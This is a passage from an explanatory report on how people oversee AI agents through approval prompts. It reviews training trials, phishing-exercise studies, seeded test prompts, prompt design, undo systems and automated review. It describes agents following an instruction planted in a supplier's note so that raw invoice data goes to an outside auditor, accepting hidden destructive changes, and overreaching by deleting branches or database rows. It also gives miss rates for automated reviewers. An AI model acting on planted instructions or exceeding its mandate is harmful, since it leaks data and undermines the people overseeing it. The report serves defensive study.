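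*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* reports a third favourable result, this one about errors instead of persuasion. People who had read a warning about AI errors took on less of an AI's bias in a classification task. At the end, 93% of them said they had noticed errors in its advice, compared with 81.6% of people who hadn't read a warning.

### The first warning and the thousandth prompt

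An employee who gets 50 approval prompts a day will have seen 1,000 after four working weeks, and none of the trials described here shows whether the effect of the teaching would last that long. Orchinik and Rand showed people one warning immediately before one conversation. The longest known gap between the teaching and the test was two days, in the French school.

The phone experiment by Vance and colleagues gives a better idea of what happens in the weeks after training. The students had in effect taken a short course, since they had passed a quiz on which permissions to reject. After three weeks, they still found those permissions very worrying, but they were refusing fewer of the risky apps.

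Showing the warning with every prompt might not solve this, because people would get used to the warning too. A reminder that appears only occasionally, or only before certain actions, might stay effective for longer.

Resisting persuasion is also easier than refusing an action. Ignoring a chatbot's political arguments takes no effort, because the person just keeps the view they already had, but an employee who refuses an agent's request holds up their own work. Even if people start out equally suspicious in both cases, they will probably give up that suspicion sooner at an approval prompt.

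The content of the warning may not carry over well either. Orchinik and Rand based theirs on the idea that people resist when they recognise an attempt to persuade them. An agent that has misunderstood "clean up old branches" isn't trying to persuade anyone, and its request to delete branches looks like ordinary work. A warning about persuasion seems more relevant when an agent argues for an action in well-written prose, or when an attacker has planted an instruction in an email the agent has read. It might then help employees give the explanation less weight and look at the recipient or the file instead.

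### Knowing, intending and doing

A course that changes what people know or intend to do may not change what they do. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat trust as a state of mind and overreliance as behaviour, and point out that people also rely on a system to save time or effort. So someone may distrust an agent and still approve its requests.

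Even when training changes behaviour, it may not improve the final decision. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, taught people about chatbots' tendency to agree with their users. Sixty participants ranked items by usefulness in survival scenarios, discussed the ranking with a chatbot and then submitted a final one. When participants had been trained to get more critical answers, the chatbot was much less likely to repeat their mistakes in the same positions, but their final rankings were no more accurate than those of people who had learned only general tips. Both groups had seen a short video about AI's limits, so the trial can't show what effect the video had.

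The table separates what people reported about themselves from what they did.

| Trial | Knowledge and attitudes | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru | Felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not significantly about its limits | Rejected more correct advice, with no significant change for wrong advice |
| Clerc and colleagues | Opinions of AI barely changed | Accepted fewer flawed questions and asked more follow-ups |
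| Fan and colleagues | Rated their own AI literacy higher; trust in AI fell about equally in both groups | Less often paid or chose the promoted hotel |
| Orchinik and Rand | Political views shifted about half as much | One choice between two charities, which counted towards the attitude score in the first experiment |
| Koyuturk and colleagues | None reported | Got less imitative advice but made no better final decisions |

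Judging by the first two rows, a feedback form may not show whether a course improved people's decisions. The Estonian students felt better informed but made no better decisions. The French pupils' decisions improved, though their questionnaire answers hardly changed. Clerc and colleagues also found almost no correlation between pupils' self-rated knowledge and opinions of AI and their performance on the science problems. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study in which people who knew more about AI overestimated their own performance with ChatGPT more than novices did.

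None of the five trials measured intentions separately, but in Yan's experiment, rule-writers often approved actions they had earlier answered "never" to. A signed promise to review every request carefully is therefore weak evidence that an employee will do so.

AI errors can still mislead people after much longer training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment.

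The 14 points are an average over all six cases. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read a flawed recommendation was probably greater. Every doctor had received the training, so the trial can't show how much worse untrained doctors would have done. But the errors had a large effect even after 20 hours of training, which is probably far more than most employees will get. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, found that AI-trained doctors scored 7.6 points higher when each recommendation came with a rating of its likely accuracy, so training had left room for improvement.

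People may not know when an AI has misled them. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 medical students a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then had them diagnose a case before and after consulting a chatbot. The chatbot improved the accuracy of 65 students and worsened that of 26. Both groups reported being influenced more by the chatbot than students whose accuracy stayed the same, so they could tell that it had changed their minds but apparently not whether the change was for the better. The study had no comparison group without the lecture.

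Knowing the task itself appears to protect people more, though only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

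If approval prompts work the same way, programmers should benefit more from learning what a deletion command does to a shared server than from learning how language models produce text. Office workers would likewise benefit more from learning who may see a file, which supplier details are current and what the company never sends by email. But radiologists acquire their skill over years, and a short course would give employees only a small part of such knowledge.

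### What too much distrust costs

Warnings about AI usually focus on excessive trust. Ibrahim and colleagues cite Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 described relying on automation too much (misuse) and too little (disuse) as opposite errors. People who have seen a system fail may then ignore its accurate recommendations or stop using it, which is known as algorithm aversion. In Peters and Scharlau's experiment, people's confidence in the AI did not fully recover even after its advice improved.

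An employee who gets 50 prompts a day sees 12,500 in a working year of 250 days. If one request in 2,000 is harmful, about six of those are harmful. The invented course of general warnings raises the catch rate from 14% to 30%, which stops one more harmful action a year. It also raises the false refusal rate from 3% to 10%, which adds about 875 needless refusals. At two minutes each, these take 29 hours, which costs $1,750 at $60 an hour.

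That can still be worthwhile for an employer who would lose $20,000 from the average harmful action, even though *d′* has fallen slightly. But employees have to interrupt their work three or four more times every day, and will probably never learn which refusal prevented the harm. Many would presumably go back to approving everything, and some might write a broad allow rule to stop the prompts. A course that makes people too suspicious could therefore lead to less oversight than before.

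The harm from a needless refusal also depends on what the employee does next. In the French school, pupils who had not taken the workshop got worse results when they replaced a good suggested question with one of their own, but pupils who had taken it did not. An employee who can tell the agent what to change will lose less time than one who only clicks "Cancel" and waits for another attempt, so a course could cover how to refuse as well as when.

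Most of the needless refusals come from being suspicious of every prompt. Suppose again that 90% of harmful requests are among the 10% of prompts that involve deleting, paying, publishing or sending something outside the company. If employees become stricter only with those prompts, the same change in refusal rates stops 0.9 more harmful actions a year instead of one. The additional needless refusals fall from about 875 a year to 87, or from three or four a day to fewer than two a week. Employees are much more likely to tolerate that for a whole year. A course can produce this change by teaching them which prompts to be suspicious of, even if it doesn't improve their judgement of any single request.

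## Do drills and practice work better than lessons?

An employee can finish a course knowing which approval prompts deserve suspicion and still approve them a few weeks later, as the students in the phone experiment did with risky apps. Practice might have a longer-lasting effect because it takes place during ordinary work and shows people their own mistakes. Many employers already run practice exercises for phishing, fraudulent emails that try to get people to click a link or enter a password. These exercises provide the most workplace evidence on whether people can learn to catch a rare danger while busy with something else. Most of the large studies with a comparison group find that the exercises help very little.

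### What phishing exercises achieve

In a phishing exercise, an employer sends its staff a fake scam email without warning them. Anyone who clicks the link sees a page explaining the clues they missed, on the theory that people learn best just after a mistake. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues tested this theory on 19,789 staff of UC San Diego Health, a large healthcare provider, with one fake email a month for eight months in 2023. The provider randomly divided its staff into five groups. Four saw some form of training page when they clicked, and the fifth saw only an error message.

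The trained groups' click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the untrained group's. That difference is statistically significant but small compared with the effect of the email's content. A message about resetting an Outlook password drew clicks from 1.8% of recipients, while one about vacation policy drew clicks from 30.8%.

More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of all sessions. The exercise also taught nothing to people who didn't click. About nine in ten people didn't click in a typical month, although 56% of staff clicked at least once over the eight months.

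Some of the training pages asked questions about an example email, which is closer to practice than reading is. People who finished one of these interactive sessions later had 19% lower odds of clicking than people in the same groups who hadn't finished one. Finishing a plain-text page brought no such benefit. Ho and colleagues see this as some evidence that the questions taught people something, because if finishers were just more conscientious, those who finished the plain text should have done better too. But the interactive sessions took more effort to finish, so the people who finished them may have been unusually conscientious. The trial can't rule this out, because people chose for themselves whether to finish.

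In a longer experiment, training backfired. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed more than 14,000 employees of a large company through eight fake emails in 15 months. Half of the employees reached a training page if they fell for one. That half made 2,730 dangerous mistakes, such as entering a password, compared with 2,155 in the half without training. A false sense of security may partly explain this. Among questionnaire respondents who remembered the page, 43% agreed that it had made them feel safe, and 40% agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Nobody had to read the page, so the result doesn't show what compulsory training would do.

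Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, found something similar in the records of 19,341 university employees, who received fake emails in 17 rounds between 2016 and 2020. People who clicked in one round clicked in the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% of people who hadn't clicked. Some people are always more likely to click, which explains part of the gap. After adjusting for that, Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking and then seeing the training page raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. The increase nearly disappeared when the page framed its advice around emotions or rules of thumb and also urged people to report suspicious emails. The study was not randomised, so the estimates depend on how well the statistical analysis separates the effect of one click from a lasting tendency to click.

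Compulsory training had a better result in one study. In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025) sent more than 13,000 fake phishing emails to about 1,300 employees of 20 companies in a European group over a year. Anyone who fell for one had to complete a short course before going back to work. The rate of successful attacks halved within six months. The programme also included a yearly online course and two company-wide sessions, and everyone took part, so there was no untrained group for comparison. The emails also varied in difficulty, from some that fooled nobody to one that fooled 36% of its recipients, so part of the decline could have come from easier emails later in the year.

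Reviews of the wider research are also more favourable to training than the big field experiments are. *A systematic review of current cybersecurity training methods* covers 142 papers, most of which report that training helped. Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg (2024) combined 69 studies and found that training improved knowledge and attitudes by about one standard deviation, which is a large effect. It improved behaviour by only about a third of a standard deviation (0.36, 95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.80), so the true effect could be zero.

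### Exercises compared with lectures

*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) comes closest to a direct test of practice against lessons. A US financial technology company randomly assigned its staff to three groups. One group watched videos and took a quiz. Another did the same and then worked through interactive exercises, picking out the suspicious features of sample emails. A third, smaller group had no training until the study was over. Everyone received one fake phishing email within three months of the training.

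| Training | People | Clicked the link | Reported the email |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 462 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Videos and quiz | 6,023 | 10.6% | 9.5% |
| Videos, quiz and exercises | 6,026 | 10.4% | 9.9% |

None of these differences is statistically significant. With about 6,000 people in each trained group, the comparison between them has a margin of error of about 1.1 points, so adding the exercises probably reduced clicking by little more than a point, if at all. The comparison with untrained staff has a margin of nearly three points, so a benefit as large as the 1.7 points in San Diego is still possible.

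The exercises took place in a training module where everyone knew they were looking for fakes, so people practised recognising a fake but not remembering to look for one on a busy day. Rozema and Davis found a hint, which they treat as marginal, that training helped with the hardest emails but made people click more on easy ones.

Lessons did no better in San Diego, where all staff had to take an annual security course but took it on different dates. If the course worked but its effect faded, people who had just taken it should have clicked on fewer phishing emails than those who had taken it 11 months earlier. Ho and colleagues found no significant relationship between clicking and the time since the course.

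### A reminder may matter more than the lesson

Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, tested which part of a phishing exercise has an effect. Each of 4,554 employees at a Swiss company received three fake emails over six weeks. Some saw a training page as soon as they entered a password on a fake website. Others saw no training page but received an email the next morning, copied to their manager, warning that a second failure would mean compulsory training. In a control group, employees who failed never learned that they had.

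Among people who fell for at least one email, 7.9% of the control group fell for all three, compared with 0.7% of those who saw the training page and 1.5% of those who received the warning. The first warning contained no lesson, yet it worked about as well as the training. Lain and colleagues conclude that the exercise helps by reminding people of the danger, not by teaching them about it. In interviews, even people who had failed repeatedly felt they had learned nothing new from the training material.

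The evidence for this conclusion is thin, because those percentages represent about ten people, one person and two people. The email also threatened a consequence and involved the manager, so it was more than a reminder. But the conclusion fits the San Diego results, where people in the trained groups improved slightly although most had hardly looked at the training.

The same experiment tested several refinements that employers might try with approval prompts. Sending the training the next morning worked as well as showing it immediately, so a drill doesn't have to interrupt someone in a hurry. Promising a box of chocolates for reporting a fake email had no measurable benefit. Compulsory training for people who had failed twice did not significantly improve their results, which weakens the case for copying the programme that Tóth and colleagues studied.

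If reminders are what help, they have to come often. Lain and colleagues cite earlier research in which the effect of a phishing exercise lasted about 10 to 30 days. Knowledge seems to last only a little longer. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which scores on security quizzes had fallen back to their old level after four or five months, and one in which the gain was gone after a month.

### An email from a stranger and a prompt from a chosen tool

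A harmful approval prompt resembles a phishing email because it is rare, looks routine and arrives while the employee is thinking about something else. But much phishing training teaches people to doubt the sender, for example by looking for an odd address or clumsy spelling. An approval prompt has no such signs because it really does come from the agent, a tool the employee chose and which has probably behaved well hundreds of times. A programmer who checked only where the request came from would have approved deleting the team's shared branches.

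People generally know what they asked their agent to do, whereas someone who receives an email about a new vacation policy may not know whether the policy has changed. Practice in comparing a request with one's own instruction might therefore work better than practice in spotting fakes, provided that the approval prompt shows what the action will do. Phishing exercises don't involve this comparison, so we can't tell from them how much it would help.

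Most of the other differences make approval prompts harder than phishing emails. Refusing an agent's request often has a downside, while ignoring a suspicious email usually doesn't. People who click on a phishing link also get a second chance to notice the deception, which an approval doesn't offer. Lain and colleagues counted a failure in their 2024 experiment only when someone entered a password, because many people open a link to inspect the website before deciding whether to trust it.

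Colleagues also offer less protection against a mistaken approval than against a phishing email. In the 15-month phishing experiment, about 10% of employees' reports arrived within five minutes of the fake email, which would give a company time to block a real one before most recipients had opened it. An agent, by contrast, usually asks one person and acts as soon as that person approves.

Employers should therefore expect drills with approval prompts to work no better than phishing exercises, unless the drills make good use of what employees know about their own tasks.

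### Practising with an agent that gets things wrong

People come to trust an agent through a run of good results, so a drill could interrupt the run with a deliberate mistake. In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose drills in which an organisation secretly makes an AI system perform worse, then watches whether people follow its advice on problems they would have solved better alone. In one of their examples, a doctor plants small but important mistakes in a chatbot's diagnoses, and medical students pass if they report all of them.

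The organisation first has to decide which mistakes to plant and whether it could stop the drill before anyone was harmed. Hunter and colleagues suggest not running drills during emergencies, and perhaps letting some staff suspend them. Where a mistake could be catastrophic, as in the control of nuclear weapons, they would allow drills only in a separate training environment. After a drill, the organisation checks for damage and explains to the person what happened. Someone who fails gets a simple warning at first, and a course only if they keep failing.

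Hunter and colleagues model their proposed reliance drills on phishing exercises and report no trial of them, so the weak results of phishing exercises are a reason to doubt the drills too. Reliance drills might work better than phishing exercises, because participants in Peters and Scharlau's experiment responded to an AI's mistakes but hardly to an instruction to be sceptical. Seeing mistakes may therefore make people more careful than hearing about them does. But the experiment tested how people responded as the mistakes happened, not whether they stayed careful through weeks of correct advice.

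By definition, a reliance drill is meant to catch people who would have done better on their own, so its test prompts should contain only mistakes they could have recognised. A request to run "cargo build" with an altered component would be unsuitable, because nobody could tell from the prompt that it was harmful. To find suitable prompts, an employer could show each candidate to a few colleagues who know the task and have plenty of time, and keep the ones that most of them refuse.

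Hunter and colleagues suggest instructing a chatbot to give a convincing wrong answer. That would be reckless with an agent that has access to real files, because the agent might carry out the wrong action. It is safer for the approval software to display a fake prompt that triggers no action. The software should add this as an extra prompt and not replace the text of a real one, as Anthropic did in its experiment. Otherwise an employee who approves the fake prompt may also approve a real action they have never seen.

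Airport security has long used a version of this idea. Software inserts pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags, then tells the screener that they were fake. This gives screeners practice on the job and means they see weapons more often. A few fakes per shift don't distract screeners, because watching for weapons is their whole job. But employees who use agents have other work to do and would tolerate far fewer interruptions.

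Occasional test cases may not be enough to keep people alert. In one study, radiologists missed 30% of cancers in their ordinary work even though researchers had slipped extra cancers into it.

### The numbers behind a seeded-prompt programme

Suppose a company has 300 employees who use agents, shows each of them one seeded prompt per quarter, and finds that 60 people refuse it. The catch rate is 20%, with a margin of error of

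1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 300) ≈ 0.045,

or about 4.5 points either way. That is precise enough to tell the company that most harmful requests would get through. It is not enough to rank departments, because a department of 30 people would have a margin of about 14 points.

Finding out whether training works takes more people. A company needs about 290 people with training and 290 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 20% to 30%, at the usual 5% significance level. The company with 300 employees could train half of them and collect enough results in two quarters, but the second test would be less informative because failing the first might have made people more careful. Detecting an improvement as small as the 1.7 points in San Diego would take about 9,000 people per group. Most employers have too few employees to tell an effect that small from chance, and they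 could easily mistake a chance difference for a result of the training.

The company also has to track the false refusal rate, which it can estimate from the ordinary requests that people refuse. If training raises the catch rate from 20% to 30% but false refusals rise from 3% to 6%, *d′* stays at about 1.0, so people are refusing more often without getting better at telling bad requests from ordinary ones.

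Measuring attention is much easier than sustaining it. An employee who answers 60 prompts a day sees about 3,900 in a quarter of 65 working days. The next table compares testing schedules for that employee, assuming that one real request in 2,000 is harmful.

| Tests per employee | Tests among all prompts | Share of harmful-looking prompts that are tests |
|---|---|---|
| One a quarter | 1 in 3,900 | 34% |
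| One a week | 1 in 300 | 87% |
| Three a week | 1 in 100 | 95% |

One test a quarter raises the share of harmful-looking prompts an employee sees from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 1,300, which is probably still far too low to counter the low-prevalence effect. If each test's effect as a reminder lasts 10 to 30 days, it has also worn off for most of the quarter. Three tests a week would raise the share to about 1 in 95, but nobody knows whether that is enough for approval prompts.

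Frequent tests also change what an employee gains from reading prompts. Suppose that anyone who approves a test has to spend five minutes on an explanation, and that employees catch half of the tests if they read prompts and none if they don't. With three tests a week, reading saves an average of 7.5 minutes of explanations. But reading all 300 of the week's prompts, at 15 seconds each, takes 75 minutes, so an employee who cared only about their own time would still approve prompts without reading them.

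The result changes if the company places tests only among the riskier prompts, such as payments and deletions. If these make up a tenth of all prompts, reading them takes 7.5 minutes a week, exactly as much time as it saves. Any further benefit, such as avoiding a real accident, then makes reading worthwhile. Tests placed this way would also teach employees which prompts to read.

### Deception and blame

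A seeded prompt deceives employees, who may object even if it does no damage. Phishing exercises offer some precedents for limiting the harm. Employees in the San Diego and Swiss studies knew that their employer sometimes sent fake emails, but not when. UC San Diego Health promised staff that the results would not affect their employment. The company that Rozema and Davis studied ruled out very distressing stories, such as a family emergency. Lain and colleagues explained their 2024 experiment to all participants afterwards and let them withdraw their data, which 14 did.

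The Swiss employees Lain and colleagues interviewed were mostly positive about the exercises. But only 25 people agreed to an interview, and their company had run such exercises for years. Ho and colleagues cite other studies that found more stress and fatigue among staff. Fake prompts might cause more resentment than fake emails, because they interfere with a tool people rely on for their work.

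Some of the interviewed employees also mistook the test for a real attack and thought the training page meant the IT department had stopped it. The same confusion would be dangerous with agents, because someone who approves a seeded prompt and sees nothing happen may conclude that the software blocks harmful actions anyway. The explanation has to make clear that the employer invented the request and that a real one would have gone ahead.

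Employees may also start to assume that alarming prompts are probably drills. With three drills a week, 95% of harmful-looking prompts would be fake, so that assumption would nearly always be right. This is a problem if employees approve drills to save time, but not if they routinely refuse them. Refusing a drill should therefore take one click and let the agent continue immediately, while approving one should take longer.

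The evidence is mixed on holding individuals responsible for their results. The warning email copied to managers in the Swiss experiment suggests that mild consequences can help, but Lain and colleagues also cite evidence that penalties do more harm than good. A few tests are also too few to judge a person by. An employee who would catch 60% of harmful requests, far more than Anthropic's testers did, still has an 87% chance of failing at least one of four quarterly tests, while one who would catch only 20% has a 59% chance of passing at least one.

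Some people fail much more often than others, as Hydari and colleagues found, but more training may not help them. Ho and colleagues describe an earlier study in which employees who had failed at least five phishing tests had to take an intensive course. They still failed more often than their colleagues afterward.

Penalties would also fall on the wrong people. An employee who has switched off approval prompts, or written an allow rule that covers every command, will rarely see a test, while a colleague who kept the prompts on will see more of them and fail some. If failing has unpleasant consequences, employees have good reason to turn the prompts off or to move their work to an AI tool that the company can't monitor, a risk that Hunter and colleagues mention. A company should at least report how many employees it could not test because they see no prompts, since a catch rate that leaves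 them out will look too good.

### Learning to spot only the tests

A rising catch rate may mean only that employees have learned what the tests look like. In the 15-month phishing experiment, a short warning above the email cut dangerous mistakes by about two-thirds, from 2,994 to 998. But the company put these warnings only on its own fake emails, so some employees may have learned to connect the warning with a test, as Lain and colleagues point out.

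Employees might similarly learn to recognize seeded prompts if they always arrive on a Monday, show an unfamiliar file name or have nothing to do with the current task. An employee who had asked an agent to book a train would easily spot a sudden request to delete the customer database, but that wouldn't teach them to notice when the agent had booked the wrong date. Good tests have to build on what the employee is doing, for instance by adding one extra recipient to an email they asked for. Such tests take more effort to write, and the software needs access to the employee's work to create them.

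Employees can also warn each other about tests. Tóth and colleagues divided staff into 30 groups that received different emails, partly to limit such warnings. A company could do the same with seeded prompts by drawing them at random from a large collection and retiring each one after a few weeks.

Even varied tests may teach less than they seem to. In the university records, clicking on one fake email raised the chance of clicking on the next by about 11 percentage points if the two used identical persuasion tactics, and by about 4 points if they had none in common. If people had learned to recognise the trick that fooled them, the increase should have been smaller when the tactics matched. An employee who has failed a test about a wrong recipient may therefore be no better at catching the next one.

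Changes in the difficulty of the tests can also hide progress or make it appear where there is none. Rozema and Davis rated their fake emails on the Phish Scale, a method from the US standards agency NIST that considers how many clues an email contains and how well its story fits the recipient's work. People clicked on 7.0% of the easy emails and 15.0% of the hard ones, a far larger difference than any effect of training in that trial. A manager who has to report fewer failures could do so by choosing easier tests.

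A similar scale for seeded prompts could rate how clearly the screen shows the problem and how well the request fits the task. The company could then give trained and untrained employees the same mix of easy and hard prompts, in random order, and compare their catch rates over the same weeks. A change in the catch rate from one quarter to the next would mostly reflect which prompts the company chose.

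## What can better prompts do that training cannot?

Training would not have helped the events coordinator who approved emailing a spreadsheet with hidden medical notes, because the approval prompt showed only the file's name. A prompt that listed the hidden columns would have given the coordinator a reason to refuse. Designers can also time prompts better, make dangerous requests look different from routine ones, or reduce the number of prompts by letting software handle routine requests.

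### Showing what the action will do

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four prompts on problems of this kind. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. An instruction planted in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so only someone who knows how the agent made the file can see that sending it breaks the user's rule.

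The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four prompts. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them harmful. The conventional prompt briefly described the action, and the second added exact details such as the file and recipient. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the log but arranged them around the outcome. It quoted the user's restriction and stated, just above the buttons, that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It did not label this a violation, so reviewers still had to compare the action with the restriction.

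| Prompt | Catch rate | False refusal rate | *d′* | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 16 seconds |
| With exact details | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 23 seconds |
| With instruction and log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 39 seconds |
| Arranged around the outcome | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 33 seconds |

The *d′* values, calculated from the group averages, rise with each prompt, so people who had more information seem to have become better at telling harmful requests from legitimate ones, as well as somewhat stricter. Few of the lessons about AI had that effect. Most of the gain came from supplying the information. Rearranging it raised the catch rate by another 8 points, but after statistical adjustment the true effect could be anything from a 20-point gain to a 4-point loss.

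The fourth prompt did no better than the log when a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps. People approved 7 of 30 such harmful requests with each. The fourth prompt also took twice as long to read as the conventional prompt. If one request in 2,000 were harmful and the catch rates carried over, employees who read every prompt would spend about 24 hours per harmful action stopped, compared with 20 hours for the conventional prompt. Someone who already skips short prompts is unlikely to read long ones fifty times a day, so detailed prompts make most sense when there are few of them.

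The statement about the outcome also has to be right. In this design, separate software records what the agent does and which files it made from which sources, without relying on the agent's account. In a test without human reviewers, the software flagged 107 of 120 harmful steps and wrongly flagged 5 of 120 legitimate ones. It detected 86% of violations that depended on earlier steps when it could see everything the agent did, but only 64% when some records were missing. When it lacked evidence, it returned "unknown", which is more informative than no result. A confident but mistaken summary could still mislead people, as an agent's explanation can, and Hossain and colleagues did not test whether reviewers would notice one.

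### Changing how the prompt looks and works

In the phone experiment by Vance and colleagues, students whose warnings kept changing in appearance continued to refuse more of the risky apps than students whose warnings always looked the same. Without further teaching, the changing design preserved much of what the students had learned. But it only slowed the decline, and an employee who answers 50 prompts a day, about ten times as many as the students saw, might get used to the variations too.

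It may be better to keep routine prompts plain and make the dangerous ones different. In a 2025 paper, Vance and colleagues found that habituation to routine notifications carried over less to security warnings that looked different or required a different kind of response. An agent could use its normal dialog for a web lookup and a distinctive one for a permanent deletion. This works only if the software can recognise dangerous requests and rarely shows the distinctive dialog for anything else.

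Some designs make approval harder. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues developed dialogs, a few of which temporarily blocked a risky choice to draw attention to the important information. Other designs make people think before they accept an AI's suggestion, for instance by having them decide first. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos which found that such "cognitive forcing" can reduce overreliance. It doesn't fit approval prompts neatly, because the prompt is itself the suggestion. But accounting software could ask a clerk to type the amount from the supplier's invoice before it displays the agent's figure. That would catch a wrong amount even if the clerk had stopped reading prompts, though a similar step for every web lookup would be intolerable.

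### Asking at a better moment

A prompt before every action interrupts people constantly, while a single check at the end can come too late. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) looked for a schedule in between. They observed that when a result looks wrong, people go back through the agent's steps to find the first mistake, correct it, and wait while the agent redoes everything after it. Longer gaps between checks leave more steps to search and redo.

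If each step is right with probability *p*, a stretch of *n* steps contains at least one error with probability 1 − *p*ⁿ. For ten steps, that probability is 65% if each step is 90% reliable and 10% if each is 99% reliable. The researchers' model places checkpoints to minimize the total of the time spent on checks and the expected time spent searching for errors and redoing work.

Forty-eight people tried the schedule while supervising a simulated agent as it shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Compared with a single check at the end, the scheduled checks cut the average time per task from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.54%. They cut the time by about 29% when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Thirty-nine of the participants preferred the scheduled checks.

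This evidence is more about efficiency than safety. The model accounted only for time, and the experiment had no condition in which people approved each action in advance. The checks came after the agent had acted, which works for an edited image but not for a sent email. For that reason, Zhou and colleagues suggest considering compulsory checks for high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems. The simulated agent was also right on each step only 87.5% to 93% of the time, and six of every seven tasks contained a mistake. With a more reliable agent, the same model would schedule fewer checks and save less time.

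Asking users to approve a plan before the work starts can catch a misunderstanding even earlier. Zhou and colleagues note that early errors often come from a poorly communicated goal, and a user could spot that kind of misunderstanding in the plan. But the plan can't show a problem that arises only later, such as an instruction planted in a supplier's note.

### Letting people undo the action

If the user can undo an action, the agent doesn't need permission first. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes a file system that holds an agent's changes separately until the user accepts them. After each command, the agent receives a list of the changed files and can restore an earlier state.

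The researchers gave Claude Code 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code-checking command that deleted files. With the ordinary file system, Claude Code avoided the damage in only one task. With the new file system, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it accepted the damage because the changes seemed to fit the task. For example, it treated the deletion of a source folder as a normal part of deploying a program. The original files were still safe, so a user could have rejected the changes, but no people took part, and it is unknown whether they would have done so. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which made the damage easier to find.

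The system also interrupted users less often, making 0.4 requests per task on 112 routine file tasks, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code's own prompts. It completed about as many tasks. Its requests name the file or folder outside the project that the agent is trying to access, so an employee can judge a request such as "May the agent open your tax folder?" without knowing how to read a command.

*Aegis OS* (2026) takes this further by asking for approval only once, when the agent is ready to make its changes permanent. In 50 scripted programming tasks of 30 actions each, this cut the number of prompts by 94%, from about 17 per task to one. No people took part here either, and the waiting time was calculated by assuming five seconds per prompt. Five seconds might be enough to approve one command, but not to check the combined result of 29 earlier steps. A final review has the advantage of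 showing what changed instead of what a command might do, but without a good summary, people will skim it as they skim prompts.

Nothing can undo a leak. Of the reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that involved actual harm or a demonstrated attack, 17% were about leaked secrets such as passwords and access keys. Payments and messages to customers are also hard to take back. A delay before sending would help with some of these, but only if the employee noticed the mistake in time.

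Sandboxes prevent some irreversible harm and remove many prompts. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how the company also limits network access for the agent its staff use. The agent can reach expected destinations freely and can't reach forbidden ones, so it has to ask only about unfamiliar ones. But a badly fitted sandbox can create prompts. If it blocks a legitimate command, some products offer to rerun the command outside the sandbox, and repeated offers push people to turn the sandbox off. An agent can also still delete anything the sandbox lets it edit.

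### Having software review first

Anthropic's automated review handles many of the requests that would otherwise become prompts. According to Anthropic, the reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages and files it has read, so a persuasive explanation or planted instruction can't influence the decision. A quick first check flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of real cases of overreach. A slower second check, which looks only at the flagged actions, cut needless blocks to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. Anthropic chose to miss more overreach rather than block more legitimate work.

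In Anthropic's flagged coding sessions, severe unrequested harm was less common with automated review (2.4%) than with manual approval (6.3%). A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, and separately graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm graded 7 or higher, such as deleting rows from a live database, counted as severe, but the gap was present at every level.

That is consistent with automated review preventing harm, but doesn't prove it. People who approve manually may do so because their work is riskier, and the model that graded the sessions may have misjudged what users wanted. The percentages also depend on what else the safety systems flagged. If they flagged more harmless sessions under automated review, the percentage for automated review would be lower even if it prevented no harm.

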